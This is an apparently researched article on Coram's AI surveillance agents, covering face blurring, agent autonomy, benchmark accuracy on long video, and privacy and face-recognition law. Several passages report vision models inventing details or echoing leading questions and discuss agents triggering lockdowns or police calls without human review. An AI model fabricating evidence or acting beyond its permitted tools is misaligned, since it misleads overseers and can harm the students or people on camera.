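The agent can now cut a clip of each fight, blur the faces and write the report. Business Insider doesn't explain how Coram blurs them. The usual method is to run a face detector on every frame and blur whatever it finds.

That detector has to be extremely reliable. Suppose each of the 12 clips lasts 30 seconds at 15 frames per second, with six faces in every frame. The software has to blur faces 32,400 times. If it misses 1% of them, 324 stay visible, and a viewer only has to pause on one to see a student's face. Tracking a face between frames can catch many of the missed faces. Even with a perfect blur, clothes, hair and height stay visible, so classmates will often recognize the student. Blurring works much better at hiding students' identities from a district official who has never met them.

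Blurring makes sense for a report about where and when fights happen. But the school needs the original clips to discipline or help the students involved, so it still has to control who can open them.

Patterns require more caution than the clips do. If 12 fights are equally likely to happen on any of the five school days, the chance that at least one day has five or more is still over one in three. A language model can easily write about that day, say Tuesday, as if the cluster were meaningful, and sound confident. The pattern also depends on where the cameras are. A school normally has none in its toilets, so the report will show no fights there, however many there were. A principal who moves staff from the toilets to the cafeteria because of the report could make things worse.

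The principal can watch all 12 half-minute clips in six minutes and throw out any that show students playing. To check whether the agent missed any fights, the principal needs other records, such as teachers' reports and the school nurse's visit logs.

### What "autonomous" means

Coram calls its agents autonomous because they choose their own steps. People still ask or schedule the questions and read the answers. The Next Web writes that the system "now draws its own conclusions", which is fair, since a report on 12 fights contains dozens of small judgments that no person made.

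A system can act on a building without choosing its own steps. Coram's gun detector follows a rule that somebody set up in advance, but Coram advertises it with instant lockdowns and 911 notification, so it can do far more damage in a minute than a bad report can.

| Product | What starts it | What chooses the steps | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | A person types a phrase | The person | The person watches clips |
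| Deep Investigation | A person asks a question | The agent | A person reads the report |
| Scheduled task | The clock | The agent | The report waits for a person |
| Gun alert linked to a lockdown | The detector | A preset rule | Doors lock and the software calls 911 |

The agent apparently isn't limited to old recordings, since one of Coram's sample questions is about safety hazards "right now". A user can also find someone in the footage and, in the same conversation, set an alert for that person's return. The alert is permanent and stays active after the user closes the chat. Jain writes that agents "escalate", but doesn't say to whom or whether a person approves it first.

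Sapunov recommends that an agent only propose actions, and that a person decide whether to lock a door, send a guard or call the police. The most dependable way to enforce this is to give the agent no tools for taking those actions. An agent that can read door records but has no command for locking doors can't lock one, even if it misreads a clip. Jäckl and colleagues add ordinary code that checks every action against a list of what the agent may do at that point. Coram hasn't published its agent's list of tools, so a school should ask whether Deep Investigation can change settings or only read data.

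Even if Coram's side is read-only, a school that uses the agent through ChatGPT or Claude may also have connected the chatbot to its email, and the chatbot could then send the report on. Other companies want this kind of connection. In a July 2026 article on video reports, NVIDIA describes the finished report as "the trigger for coordinated action" across a customer's other systems. That action can be harmless, such as opening a repair ticket for a broken door. But if the next system suspends students or contacts police, it could act on a mistaken clip before anyone watches it.

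### Hundreds of agents and robot guards

Jain expects every physical space to eventually run hundreds of agents in the background. Coram's scheduled tasks are already background agents, since they run without anyone prompting them each time.

Computing power would limit how many agents a customer could run. If a building ran 300 agents and each used three minutes of GPU time an hour, they would keep 15 GPUs running constantly. Most agents could use much less, for example by checking the index for one kind of event and stopping when they find nothing. The security team's time is a tighter limit. If each of the 300 agents wrote one report a day, reading them at two minutes each would take ten hours.

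Jain's other forecast, that "every building will have robotic security", is further away. Coram has not announced a robot, and the robot dogs he mentioned to Business Insider would need an agent that can respond to live events as well as search recorded footage. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. If an agent wrongly includes two hugging students in a monthly report, a principal can delete the clip, but a robot sent to break up the hug would reach the students before anyone could review the decision.

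## How accurately AI agents search long video

"Work that used to take hours now happens in minutes," Jain wrote when he announced the funding round. That claim is about speed, not accuracy. A school might prefer a guard who watches video for six hours to a ten-minute report that misses a fight. Coram hasn't published an error rate for Deep Investigation, and nobody else appears to have tested it. The best evidence comes from customers and from researchers' tests of similar agents.

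### What customers can and can't tell

Jain's announcement gives three examples. At Hershey's Ice Cream, staff already know from the metal detector when to look. Salem High School replaced its old cameras, and Jain writes that typing a few words now replaces "hours of hallway review". This example is closer to the claim, but it describes the plain-language search at least as well as the agent. Lakepointe Church kept the cameras it already owned, and Jain doesn't mention anyone there searching video.

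In G2's *Coram AI Reviews*, an infrastructure director wrote in October 2025 that searches which used to take weeks now take hours. A school principal wrote that discipline problems that used to take hours can be settled quickly with the cameras. But a technician complained that scrolling back to an exact moment takes a little longer than on the old system. Most of these reviews date from before Coram introduced Deep Investigation in May 2026, so they are mainly evidence about Discover and Journey.

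These accounts are decent evidence of speed, because a principal who used to spend afternoons scrubbing through video would notice if that had stopped. But they are poor evidence about missed events, because people usually stop looking once they have a plausible clip. If there were four fights and the search returns three, the principal has no reason to suspect a fourth and won't mention it in a review.

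One reviewer, a vice president of research, suspected that Coram had staged its demonstration, so the reviewer's company borrowed a unit and tried obscure searches. The software found every "needle in the haystack" they looked for. This is the best customer evidence for Coram's accuracy, because the testers apparently knew what was in the footage and could notice misses. But the review doesn't include the number of searches, and a few successes could be luck.

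Another customer installed three companies' systems for a trial and judged Coram's AI accurate and reliable, "unlike some competitors", but gave no figures. G2 also lists six mentions of inaccurate detection, including a complaint about face recognition.

### From an hour of video to a week

*Perception Test 2025* (2026), the summary of a public contest, compares people and AI on questions about hour-long videos. People answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 78.0% for the best AI entry and 20.3% for random guessing. The test had only 59 questions, so the AI's true score could easily be ten points higher or lower. The leading entries relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

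Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Ultra-Long Videos with Decision Models*, tested a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Their software cuts a video into short clips, writes a caption for each and adds a transcript of any speech. A smaller model then scores every caption for how much it would help answer the question, and GPT-6.1 Sol answers from the 100 with the highest scores. For comparison, the table includes GPT-5 with the same search and GPT-5 without search, using only frames taken at even intervals.

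| Test | Length of video | GPT-5, evenly spaced frames | GPT-5 with search | GPT-6.1 Sol with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME (long) | up to an hour | 74.3% | 77.8% | 87.0% |
| EgoLifeQA | a week | 48.6% | 75.2% | 77.6% |
| EgoMemReason | a week | 27.8% | 37.2% | 44.4% |
| MM-Lifelong | a day to a month | not given | 37.1% | 46.8% |

EgoLifeQA has 500 multiple-choice questions about 50 hours of video from one person's camera glasses, according to *Agentic Very Long Video Understanding* (2026). The questions in EgoMemReason are harder and cover the same group of people. The longest part of MM-Lifelong has 105.6 hours of live-stream video spread over 51 days, according to *Bridging Modalities, Spanning Time* (2026).

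On EgoLifeQA, adding search improved GPT-5's score by nearly 27 points, while switching to the newer model added only about two. On the hour-long videos, search added four points and the newer model added nine. So with week-long video, finding the right clips matters more than using a better model to watch them. That is encouraging for Coram, which sells search, but it also means that a customer who connects Coram to a better chatbot shouldn't expect the chatbot to make up for a poor index.

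*VideoJSON* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent closer to what Coram describes. A vision-language model first turns each minute of video into a written record with a time, a description, and lists of events and people. The agent then writes small programs to search the records, reads the results and decides what to search for next. For example, to find out what someone usually did after dinner, it can write one program to find all the dinners and another to read what followed them.

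Using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the agent scored 77.4% on EgoLifeQA, about the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. On EgoMemReason it averaged 52.2%, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier system. It correctly answered 86% of the questions about the order of events but only 32% of the counting questions, on which an earlier system had reached 50%. Ordering events is fairly easy when every record has a timestamp, but counting requires the agent to find every instance and recognise repeats. Jain's example of finding every fight in a month is a counting question.

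Agents don't always beat simpler methods. In *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), an agent called VideoAgent used far more computation than two simpler search systems and did worse on most kinds of question. But in *4DMemory* (2026), which includes questions spanning more than 100 hours of video, agents with tools consistently did better than the same models working alone. A buyer can therefore infer little about a product's accuracy from the fact that it is called an agent.

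Speed looks like the easier half of Coram's promise. Once the index existed, Guo and colleagues' agent cost about 1.5 cents per question. But video from camera glasses is easier to search than security footage, because the glasses point at whatever the wearer is doing and record speech. About half of the agent's programs read speech transcripts, which wouldn't exist for the many security cameras that record no sound. Coram's agent does have door and visitor records, which might make up for some of this.

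### Fifteen cameras over four days

Security work usually involves many cameras, and scores are lower on multi-camera video. *Results of the 1st Asynchronous CASTLE Challenge* (Rossetto, Healy and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with more than 600 hours of video from 15 cameras. Ten people wore cameras for four days, and the other five cameras were fixed in place. The contest had 185 questions with four possible answers each, such as who had the first slice of Christmas cake.

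The winning team got 108 right, or 58.4%. Random guessing would get 25%, so some of those 108 were probably luck. If the system knew some answers and guessed the rest, the share it really knew was

(0.584 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.445

or about 45%. A principal who asks who started a fight doesn't give the agent four names to choose from.

For 176 of the questions, at least one of the five ranked entries answered correctly, and Rossetto and colleagues suggest that combining the methods might work better. It might, but the 176 is less impressive than it looks, because if five entries guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on about 141 questions.

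The improvements within each team are more useful, because they show what helped:

- Kanda, Tanoue and Hori (2026), in *CuriosAI Submission to the CASTLE Challenge at EgoVis 2026*, scored 50% with a system that searched for likely moments and then checked them clip by clip. It called AI models about 28 times per question. Their other system, which made about one call, scored 35%.
- Albusayes and Alyahya (2026), in *3rd Place at CVPR 2026 CASTLE Challenge*, went from 51% to 55% when they let their agent go back to the original clips for visual questions, instead of relying on the written index.
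- Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CASTLE2026 Team WDL Technical Report*, who won, went from 50% to 58% by sampling more frames.

All three teams got better results by looking at more of the video, which takes time. An agent that looked at less would be faster but make more errors, and customers would notice the speed long before they noticed the errors.

Albusayes and Alyahya also left out the five fixed cameras, the only kind a school has, because the worn cameras captured enough of each scene.

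*CrossView* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) tested models without any search. Its 6,000 questions each require footage from two to eight cameras at once, and each model received a few frames from every camera in a single pass. On the security footage, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 27.8% of the counting questions and 21.9% of those about the order of events.

There are reasons to be cautious about those numbers. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 83.2% on the same ordering questions, while no other model got above 42%. That looks more like a quirk of the questions than skill. GPT-5.2 also worded the questions from existing labels, without a person checking them. Shah and colleagues make a good case that models struggle to combine cameras in one pass, but an agent with a search tool and exact times could do much better.

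### Security footage, frame by frame

In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested four small, now dated models on real crime footage and measured both time and errors. Their software took one frame per second and asked a model a question such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" They then checked 5,909 frames by hand to see which ones showed the crime.

| Model | Relevant frames it flagged | Irrelevant frames it flagged | "Time saved" |
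|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 85% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 74% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 91% |

InstructBLIP saved the most time but was nearly useless because it flagged almost everything. "Time saved" compares the computer's processing time with the length of the video. It excludes the time a person then spends reviewing the flagged frames, which for InstructBLIP would be most of the footage. Coram's "minutes" may likewise cover only the wait for the report, not the review afterward.

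At one frame per second, a 50-second fight fills 50 frames, so a model can miss most of them and still alert a guard. Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in 87% of the fighting videos but only 23% of the shooting videos. Some of those flags may have been on the wrong frames, so it may have found fewer than 87% of the fights.

Park and colleagues asked 1,041 questions about similar footage and also checked whether the system pointed to the right moment. Their system chose the right answer 66% of the time, but the times it gave overlapped poorly with the true ones. The usual measure is

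overlap = seconds in both intervals ÷ seconds in either interval

and the average was 13.6%. If a fight lasts 50 seconds and the system returns a 50-second clip that shares 12 seconds with it, the overlap is 12 ÷ 88, or 13.6%. The average could also mean that most clips missed completely and a few were nearly perfect. The videos averaged only six minutes, so their length wasn't the main difficulty.

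### Where the errors come from

Some events fall between the sampled frames. If the software takes one frame per second, it has a 50% chance of missing a slap that lasts half a second. At one frame every five seconds, that rises to 90%. Sampling more frames helps, as it did for the CASTLE winners, but makes the index more work to build.

The index can also leave out things that the frames show. When Park and colleagues had a model answer questions from captions alone, it got 83% right with captions written by people, but only 52% with captions written by another model. If the caption for a clip reads "students in a corridor" and leaves out the punch, an agent that searches captions has little chance of finding the fight.

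AI agents can count too high or too low. *AgentCVR* (2026) gives the example of a red car that appears in two camera views, where the software has to work out whether to count one car or two. The same problem arises when two cameras film a fight. In Park and colleagues' counting example, both models reported too few.

Models also invent details. Kanda and colleagues found that their models repeated details from the question as if they had appeared in the video, and answered questions about clips that showed only a test pattern. They added rules that a model must not echo the question, must abstain when a clip contains no evidence, must say where in the picture each counted thing is, and must not claim high confidence without evidence. Leading questions can make this error more likely. "When did the boy in the red hoodie throw the first punch?" assumes that he threw it, and a model may supply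 a time even if he didn't. Asking what happened in the corridor at 12:14 is safer.

Putting events in the wrong order can be just as unfair to a student. If the camera that recorded the second punch has a clock that is 20 seconds behind, the report could identify the student who hit back as the one who started the fight.

Poor light makes most of this worse, although these studies don't give separate scores for dark footage. Many cameras switch to infrared at night and record in black and white, so a search for a red hoodie can't match the colour. Slow shutter speeds also blur anyone who moves. Still, one school employee wrote on G2 that Coram made it easy to find out who had vandalised the school at night. Few people walk around a school at night, so searching for any person may have been enough.

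### Sixteen real fights in a list of 32

Suppose a school had 20 fights in a month, and its agent had 80% recall and 50% precision. Both percentages are invented.

real fights in the report = 20 × 0.8 = 16

entries in the report = 16 ÷ 0.5 = 32

So the report lists 32 fights. Sixteen of them are something else, such as students hugging or playing, and four real fights are missing.

The principal can watch all 32 half-minute clips in 16 minutes and cross out the false entries.

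| | Entries | Real fights | False entries | Missed fights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 32 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| After the principal watches the clips | 16 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

Checking the clips doesn't reveal the four missing fights, because there are no clips of them. The corrected report may even be more misleading than the first one, because the principal has personally confirmed that every entry is real, but the total is still a fifth too low.

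The clips also have to show the right moment. If one starts after the fight has ended, the principal sees students walking away and crosses out a real fight, which raises the number of missed fights from four to five.

Missed fights also distort comparisons between months. If a software update raises recall from 80% to 95%, the agent finds 19 of 20 fights instead of 16. The school would see an increase of nearly a fifth even though students' behavior hadn't changed. Similarly, if someone knocks a camera out of position, the number of recorded fights could fall without any real improvement.

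A second list, made without the software, gives a rough idea of what is missing. Say teachers reported ten fights that month, and eight of them are also among the agent's 16. The agent found eight of the ten that teachers knew about, so its recall is about 80%, and the estimated total is

16 × 10 ÷ 8 = 20

This works only if the fights teachers see are no easier for the agent to find than the others. They probably are easier, since teachers and cameras both tend to be in busy, well-lit places, so the true total is likely higher than 20.

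### A test that would settle the claim

To test Coram's claim properly, someone independent would have to measure both time and errors on the same footage. Ten cameras filming ten hours a day for five days produce 500 hours of video. Two people could each watch all of it at four times normal speed in 125 hours, write down every relevant event and settle their disagreements. This would be expensive but feasible, and it would give a list of known events to check the agents' results against.

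A normal week may contain too few events, so actors should stage more. About 100 events would be enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within eight points either way. Some should happen in the dark, some in view of two cameras, and some between people in similar clothes. The actors should also hug and play-fight, to test whether the software records false entries. A few questions should be about events that didn't happen.

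Three groups of guards would then answer the same questions. One would use an ordinary recorder, another Coram's plain-language search, and the third Deep Investigation. None of the guards should have seen the footage or know how many events it contains. The people who mark the answers shouldn't know which group wrote them, so somebody would first have to put all the reports into the same format. Otherwise the agent's writing style would reveal which reports it wrote.

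Timing should start when a guard gets the question and stop when the guard signs the finished report, including the time spent watching clips. Graders would count false entries, misses, duplicates and wrong times, with separate totals for dark footage. The agent should get each question several times, because its answers can vary. When Guo and colleagues ran their agent five times with identical settings, its scores had a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points, even though each score was an average over many questions.

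The comparison with guards matters because people miss things too, especially at high speed. If guards with ordinary recorders found 70 of the 100 events in 40 hours, and those with Deep Investigation found 80 in two hours, Coram's claim would be true, even too modest. If the second group found only 50, it would be faster but miss more events. If it found 80 but the agent also returned 600 false entries, watching those at 30 seconds each would take five hours, so the search would no longer take "minutes".

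A school can run a small version of this test in an afternoon. It needs 20 incidents of one kind from its discipline records, all recent enough that the video still exists. Someone asks Deep Investigation for every incident of that kind during the period, without giving names, places or times, and counts how many of the 20 it finds. If it finds 16, its true recall could be from about 58% to 92%. If it finds only eight, the school shouldn't rely on it for a complete list.

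## Privacy: what leaves the building, and face recognition

Coram sells its on-site appliance partly as protection for the people it films. When Jain announced the Series B, he called the company's AI "privacy-preserving" and wrote that customers get it "without sending sensitive video to the cloud". On its search page, Coram goes further, promising that video "never leaves the building" and is "never sent to an external LLM", presumably meaning a large language model run by another company. The first promise can't be literally true, because Coram also lets customers watch, share and archive video over the internet. The continuous recording probably does stay on the appliance unless the customer pays for a cloud backup.

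### 324 megabytes a day

Coram's bandwidth figures support the narrower version. When nobody is watching video, the appliance sends out 1.5% as much data as it receives from the cameras, so it can't be uploading everything. A school can check this by measuring its internet traffic overnight.

The 30 kilobits per second that each unwatched camera uses still add up:

30,000 bits × 86,400 seconds ÷ 8 = 324 million bytes per camera per day

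That is enough for 16,200 small pictures of faces at 20 kilobytes each. A face template, the list of numbers that software computes from a face to compare it with others, might take one kilobyte, so 324,000 would fit. Some of the traffic must keep the connection open, and Coram doesn't specify what the rest contains. The low figure is therefore good evidence about whether video leaves the building, but almost no evidence about whether face data does.

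Some face data goes to the cloud. Coram explains in a help article that during an internet outage, the appliance keeps recognising faces, stores the detections and uploads them when the connection returns. The article doesn't specify whether a detection includes a picture, a template or only a time and a camera. Discover, the plain-language search, stops working during an outage, although Coram says it runs on the appliance. Both can be true if the appliance does the searching and the cloud handles logins and the web page.

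Coram's sales page *Facial Recognition Security System* says that the appliance sends "the data" to the cloud for further checks when it finds a possible match. The page also says that Coram's models "run entirely on Coram Point". Perhaps the appliance runs the first models and the cloud runs others, as with gun alerts, but then "entirely" would be wrong.

| Data | When it leaves the building | What Coram hasn't made clear |
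|---|---|---|
| Continuous recording | Only with the optional cloud backup | – |
| Live video and clips | When someone watches remotely, shares a clip or archives it | Whether its servers keep a copy of video they pass on |
| Stills | Probably with possible face and gun matches | How long the cloud keeps them, and whether pictures of all other faces go too |
| Face templates | Unknown | Where it stores them and when it deletes them |
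| Text answers | When someone reads them in a browser, ChatGPT or Claude | Whether pictures go with the text |

Customers choose most of the video transfers themselves. Coram's *AI Security Camera System for Schools and Businesses* advertises access from any web browser or phone, without a VPN (an encrypted connection into the building's network). This is convenient for a principal at home, but every remote view sends video out of the building, although encryption protects it on the way.

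Customers can keep archived clips much longer, because Coram offers free, unlimited cloud storage for them for ten years, as long as the customer stays under contract. A school that archives a fight between two 14-year-olds could still have the clip when they are 24. Customers can also give people outside the organisation access to an archive. Coram says links to shared videos expire, but anyone who has already saved a video or filmed it off the screen can keep that copy.

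### What ChatGPT or Claude receives

Customers can connect Deep Investigation to ChatGPT and Claude, which are external language models. Coram can still keep its promise about video if its own software examines the clips and passes only text to the chatbot.

A company that sends the chatbot single frames, as iSpy's Agent DVR does, could still say it never sends "video". Coram should therefore say whether its connection can return stills, thumbnails or links that the chatbot can open.

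The text can also be sensitive. An answer such as "the boy in the red hoodie left the nurse's office at 10:40 and was crying" contains no picture, but anyone at the school that day may know who he is. What happens to the text depends on the school's agreement with the chatbot's owner, and a teacher who uses a personal account may have no such agreement.

It is also unclear who runs the language model inside Deep Investigation. Coram's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect on 23 November, lists only one subprocessor (an outside company that handles data for Coram), Amazon Web Services. That suggests Coram itself doesn't send data to OpenAI or Anthropic. But the policy mainly covers website visitors and business contacts, so a different list may apply to customers' video. Amazon also rents out language models, so Coram could be using one of those. A school should ask Coram for the list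 that applies to its cameras.

### Who owns the recordings

Coram's statements about what it may do with the video conflict more seriously. In the new policy, Coram says it processes customers' video only on their instructions. In *AI Surveillance Privacy Concerns in 2026*, an article for Coram's website, Waters (2026) also promises that customers keep "full ownership" of their footage.

Coram's *Terms of Service* (2024) gave the company far more freedom. Coram could view, modify, disclose and keep recordings to provide the service, to develop its products, and for "auditing purposes and marketing purposes". One clause made the customer the owner of "Customer Data", which included video recordings, and the next made Coram the owner of "the Recordings". The tax clause mentioned Twilio, an unrelated communications company, so somebody probably adapted the document from another company's contract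 without reading it closely. The contradiction over ownership may also be accidental, but a court would still have to deal with it.

The terms don't apply to customers with a separate written agreement, which a large school district probably has. Coram may also have replaced them since 2024. But Coram has used the permission to develop products, according to its investor Mosaic Ventures, which wrote that the company had trained its search index on about 10 million images from customers. Coram now promises not to train general AI models on the staff directories that customers connect from Google Workspace. A school should get the same promise in writing for its video, and ask what happened to any images Coram has already used.

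The policy sets different routes for requests to delete sign-in data and camera video. Someone who signs in at a front desk that uses Coram's visitor system may leave a photo and driving licence details, and can ask either the host or Coram to delete them. Coram says it runs no face recognition on those photos. Cameras also film the same visitor, who must ask the customer to delete that video.

### From a face to an alert

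Face recognition begins with a detector, which finds each face in a frame. The software usually straightens and resizes the face so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A second model then turns the face into a template, which should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people.

To identify someone, the software compares the new template with stored ones, often using the same cosine similarity as a text search. If the best score is above a threshold, it reports a match. With a threshold of 0.6, a score of 0.72 would trigger an alert. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would prevent that alert, even if the match was correct.

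A face template can still work months later, unlike a match by clothing. That makes it more useful for recognising a parent whom a court has barred from the school, but also more invasive for everybody else.

Coram's *Managing Faces, Profiles, and Persons of Interest* explains how to set up alerts for a particular person. The user starts from a captured face, clicks "Create Profile" and types a name. The user then adds the profile to a watchlist called Persons of Interest and picks who gets an email and text message when a camera detects that person. Users can also upload a photo of someone no camera has filmed yet.

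Customers can include a call to emergency services in the response, and Coram advertises that these alerts come within five seconds and "without human intervention". A wrong face match could therefore bring police to a school, as a wrong gun alert did in Baltimore County, but this alert would also name a particular person.

Coram's *Introduction to Facial Recognition* recommends at least 50 pixels per foot, as for guns, and a view of the person facing the camera. It gives these limits:

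| Camera | Farthest distance for 50 pixels per foot |
|---|---|
| 5-megapixel, wide lens | 17 feet |
| 4K, wide lens | 25 feet |
| 5-megapixel, zoomed in | 98 feet |
| 4K, zoomed in | 147 feet |

At 50 pixels per foot, a face six inches wide is 25 pixels across. That is about a third of the detail that the camera maker Axis says a human viewer needs to verify a known person. So at Coram's maximum distances, a guard who opens the clip to check a match may not be able to tell whether the match is right.

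### Off by default, then on everywhere

Face recognition is off until an administrator enables it. Jain wrote in *Person of interest and face recognition* that it then runs on every camera in the organisation, and that customers couldn't switch it off for particular cameras. He said Coram planned to add that option. The later help article describes a single switch and doesn't mention one for each camera.

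This is hard to reconcile with Waters's promise that Coram limits face recognition to "specific investigations", prevents continuous identity tracking by default, and surfaces "events, not profiles". In the product, one tab shows a thumbnail of every face that any camera has captured, the next tab is called Profiles, and clicking on a face brings up that person's other appearances. "By default" is accurate because the whole feature starts switched off. But once a school turns it on to watch for one banned parent, the system also collects every pupil's face.

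A face recognition system has to compute a template for everyone who walks past, even if it compares them only with a short watchlist, as critics are often told. Such a system can delete the template a moment later if nothing matches. Coram's list of all faces shows that it keeps at least the pictures. It probably keeps templates too, since it groups each person's appearances, but it doesn't publish how long it keeps the templates.

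### Mugshots and hallway cameras

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main independent tests of face recognition. In its ongoing tests on good-quality mugshots, the best programs miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find in a database of millions. The match threshold for that result is set so that about three in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database return a false match. Coram calls its models proprietary and cites no NIST results, so we can't assume they are among the best.

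Face recognition is harder on security video than on mugshots, for which people stand still and face the camera with light on both sides of the face. Someone in a school corridor looks at a phone, walks past a bright window and passes under a camera near the ceiling. NIST's *Face in Video Evaluation* (2017) found that the best program identified 94.4% of people at a boarding gate, but the leading program at a sports arena identified between 36% and 87%, depending on the camera. Programs have improved a lot since then, so today's scores would be higher, but even a better program can't recover a face that the camera recorded from above as a blur.

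False matches depend on the length of the watchlist as well as on the program. If the chance of wrongly matching two people is f and the list has N people, then

chance of a false match per search = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ N × f

If f is one in a million and the cameras at a busy school make 10,000 searches a day, a watchlist of 20 people produces a false alert about every five days, while a list of all 1,000 pupils produces ten a day. Accuracy alone is therefore a reason to keep the watchlist short. The false alerts also wouldn't be spread evenly, because one pupil who resembles a banned adult could set one off every morning and account for most of them.

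Error rates also differ between groups. In 2019, NIST found that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, though some of the most accurate programs showed much smaller differences. If f is ten times higher for a school's pupils than in the example, the 20-person list produces two false alerts a day. Coram hasn't published error rates by group.

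Face recognition can go wrong when it is used with a watchlist of suspected shoplifters, as it did at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the chain had used low-quality pictures and received thousands of false matches, which were more common in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years.

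### Which laws apply

The US has no general federal law on biometric data, so a customer's duties depend mostly on the state and sometimes on the city.

| Place | Main rule | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Written notice and consent before collecting face templates | Private organisations |
| New York State | No buying or using face recognition | Schools, public and private |
| New York City | Signs at the entrance, and no selling of biometric data | Shops, restaurants and entertainment venues |
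| Texas | Notice and consent before capturing face geometry for a commercial purpose | Businesses |
| Portland, Oregon | No face recognition in places open to the public | Private businesses |

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the best-known state biometric privacy law because people can sue under it without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since an amendment in 2024, repeated scans of the same person count only once. This matters a lot for cameras, which might scan one employee thousands of times a year.

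An Illinois warehouse can ask its 80 employees to sign a consent form, but a shop can't realistically get written consent from everyone who walks in. If the software computes a template for each face, the shop needs consent from all of them. So Coram's face recognition is practical for very few private businesses in Illinois that are open to the public. The act exempts government agencies, so it probably doesn't stop a public school district from using face recognition.

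New York's education commissioner banned face recognition in schools in September 2023, after a dispute over a system in the Lockport district. Schools in the state can still use gun detection, which doesn't identify anyone. It is less clear whether they can use Journey, Coram's tool for following a person between cameras. Coram has written that Journey doesn't rely "solely" on face recognition, so a New York school should ask whether it uses faces when the face recognition switch is off.

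Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation. In practice, small businesses face less risk there than in Illinois, where individuals can sue, but Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition in photos.

Coram also has sites in Canada, where a 2020 case is directly relevant to the missing information about templates. The federal privacy commissioner and two provincial ones found that Cadillac Fairview, which owns shopping centres, had used cameras in its information kiosks to analyse about five million pictures of shoppers without valid consent. The company had deleted the pictures, but its supplier still had the templates, which the company said it hadn't known.

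The EU AI Act treats identifying people at a distance by their faces as high-risk. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the most detailed duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned most live face recognition by police in public places, building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage, and most emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. European data protection law restricts the use of faces to identify people regardless of the delay.

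Under the Act, the vendor will have to test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The customer will have to provide trained people to do that. In most cases, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which rules out a face alert that calls the police "without human intervention". In its 2024 terms, Coram described its hardware as for use in the United States only, but its new privacy policy names representatives in the EU and the UK. The company may be preparing to sell there, or may only be covering European visitors to its website.

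In the US, Coram puts nearly all of the legal work on the customer. In its help articles, Coram tells users to make sure face recognition is legal where they are. Its 2024 terms made the customer responsible for telling people about the system and getting each person's consent, and for Coram's losses if the customer broke its privacy obligations. Those terms divide liability between the two companies, but they don't bind the people on camera. In Illinois, a federal court let workers pursue a claim against Kronos, which supplied fingerprint time clocks to their employers, and Kronos later settled. Coram could face a similar claim if its cloud receives face templates.

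### Cheap searches of everyone's day

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019) that AI would constantly monitor camera feeds that nobody had been watching. The Next Web raises a similar objection to Coram, contrasting the company's privacy pitch with the face recognition and licence-plate reading it sells to schools, churches and workplaces.

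The work of searching video used to protect people's privacy even where no law did. A principal who wanted to know whom one pupil ate lunch with every day for a month would have needed days to find out and a good reason to try. In the study by Guo and colleagues, an agent's question about a week of video cost about 1.5 cents, which is cheap enough for someone to search out of curiosity.

Coram's main reply, local processing, doesn't address this. Keeping video on site makes it harder for Coram or a hacker to collect it. But the principal, the store manager and the employer, who have the most power over the people on camera, can search it just as easily as if it were in the cloud. Coram also allows unlimited users at no extra charge, which makes it tempting to give access to staff who don't need it.

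Many of the searches won't concern safety. Coram suggests using Deep Investigation to find out how often a waiting room was occupied. The answer is a total, which a clinic could use without identifying anyone. But the clips that answer "Were any employees working unsafely on ladders today?" show who those employees were. Waters warns that cameras installed for security can end up being used to judge workers' performance, and recommends separate access, audit trails and enforced limits on what the footage is used for. This is good advice, but it is hard to enforce such limits when the tool accepts any question.

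Blurring the faces in a finished report does nothing about the search itself, which ran on the original faces.

Audit logs are a better answer to misuse by staff, provided somebody other than the user reads them. Coram lists them among its security controls but doesn't specify whether they record the text of each question. Without that text, a log could show that a manager opened Deep Investigation at 9:12 but not that the manager asked how often a particular employee went to the toilet, which could end the manager's career.

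### 150,000 cameras

The worst breach in this industry happened at Verkada in March 2021. Business Insider reports that hackers accessed more than 150,000 live customer cameras, including some in hospitals and schools. They got in through a server that Verkada's support staff used, which gave them administrator access to the cameras.

Verkada's cameras store video on the camera itself, but this didn't stop hackers, who used the same remote access that lets a company fix a customer's camera from its own office. Coram's dashboard also reaches every customer's appliance through the cloud, so local storage alone would not protect against a similar attack. Local storage does limit how much an intruder could copy quickly, because a typical office connection would take weeks to upload a month of video from a hundred cameras. Clips already in the cloud could be copied much faster.

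In 2024 the FTC alleged that Verkada had failed to secure its systems and had misled customers about its security, including by claiming to comply with HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. Verkada agreed to set up a security programme with outside audits. It also paid $2.95 million, but that penalty was for marketing emails. Coram also advertises HIPAA compliance and a SOC 2 Type II audit. The audit is stronger evidence, because an outside firm checks over several months that the company follows its own security rules, but it can't rule out a breach.

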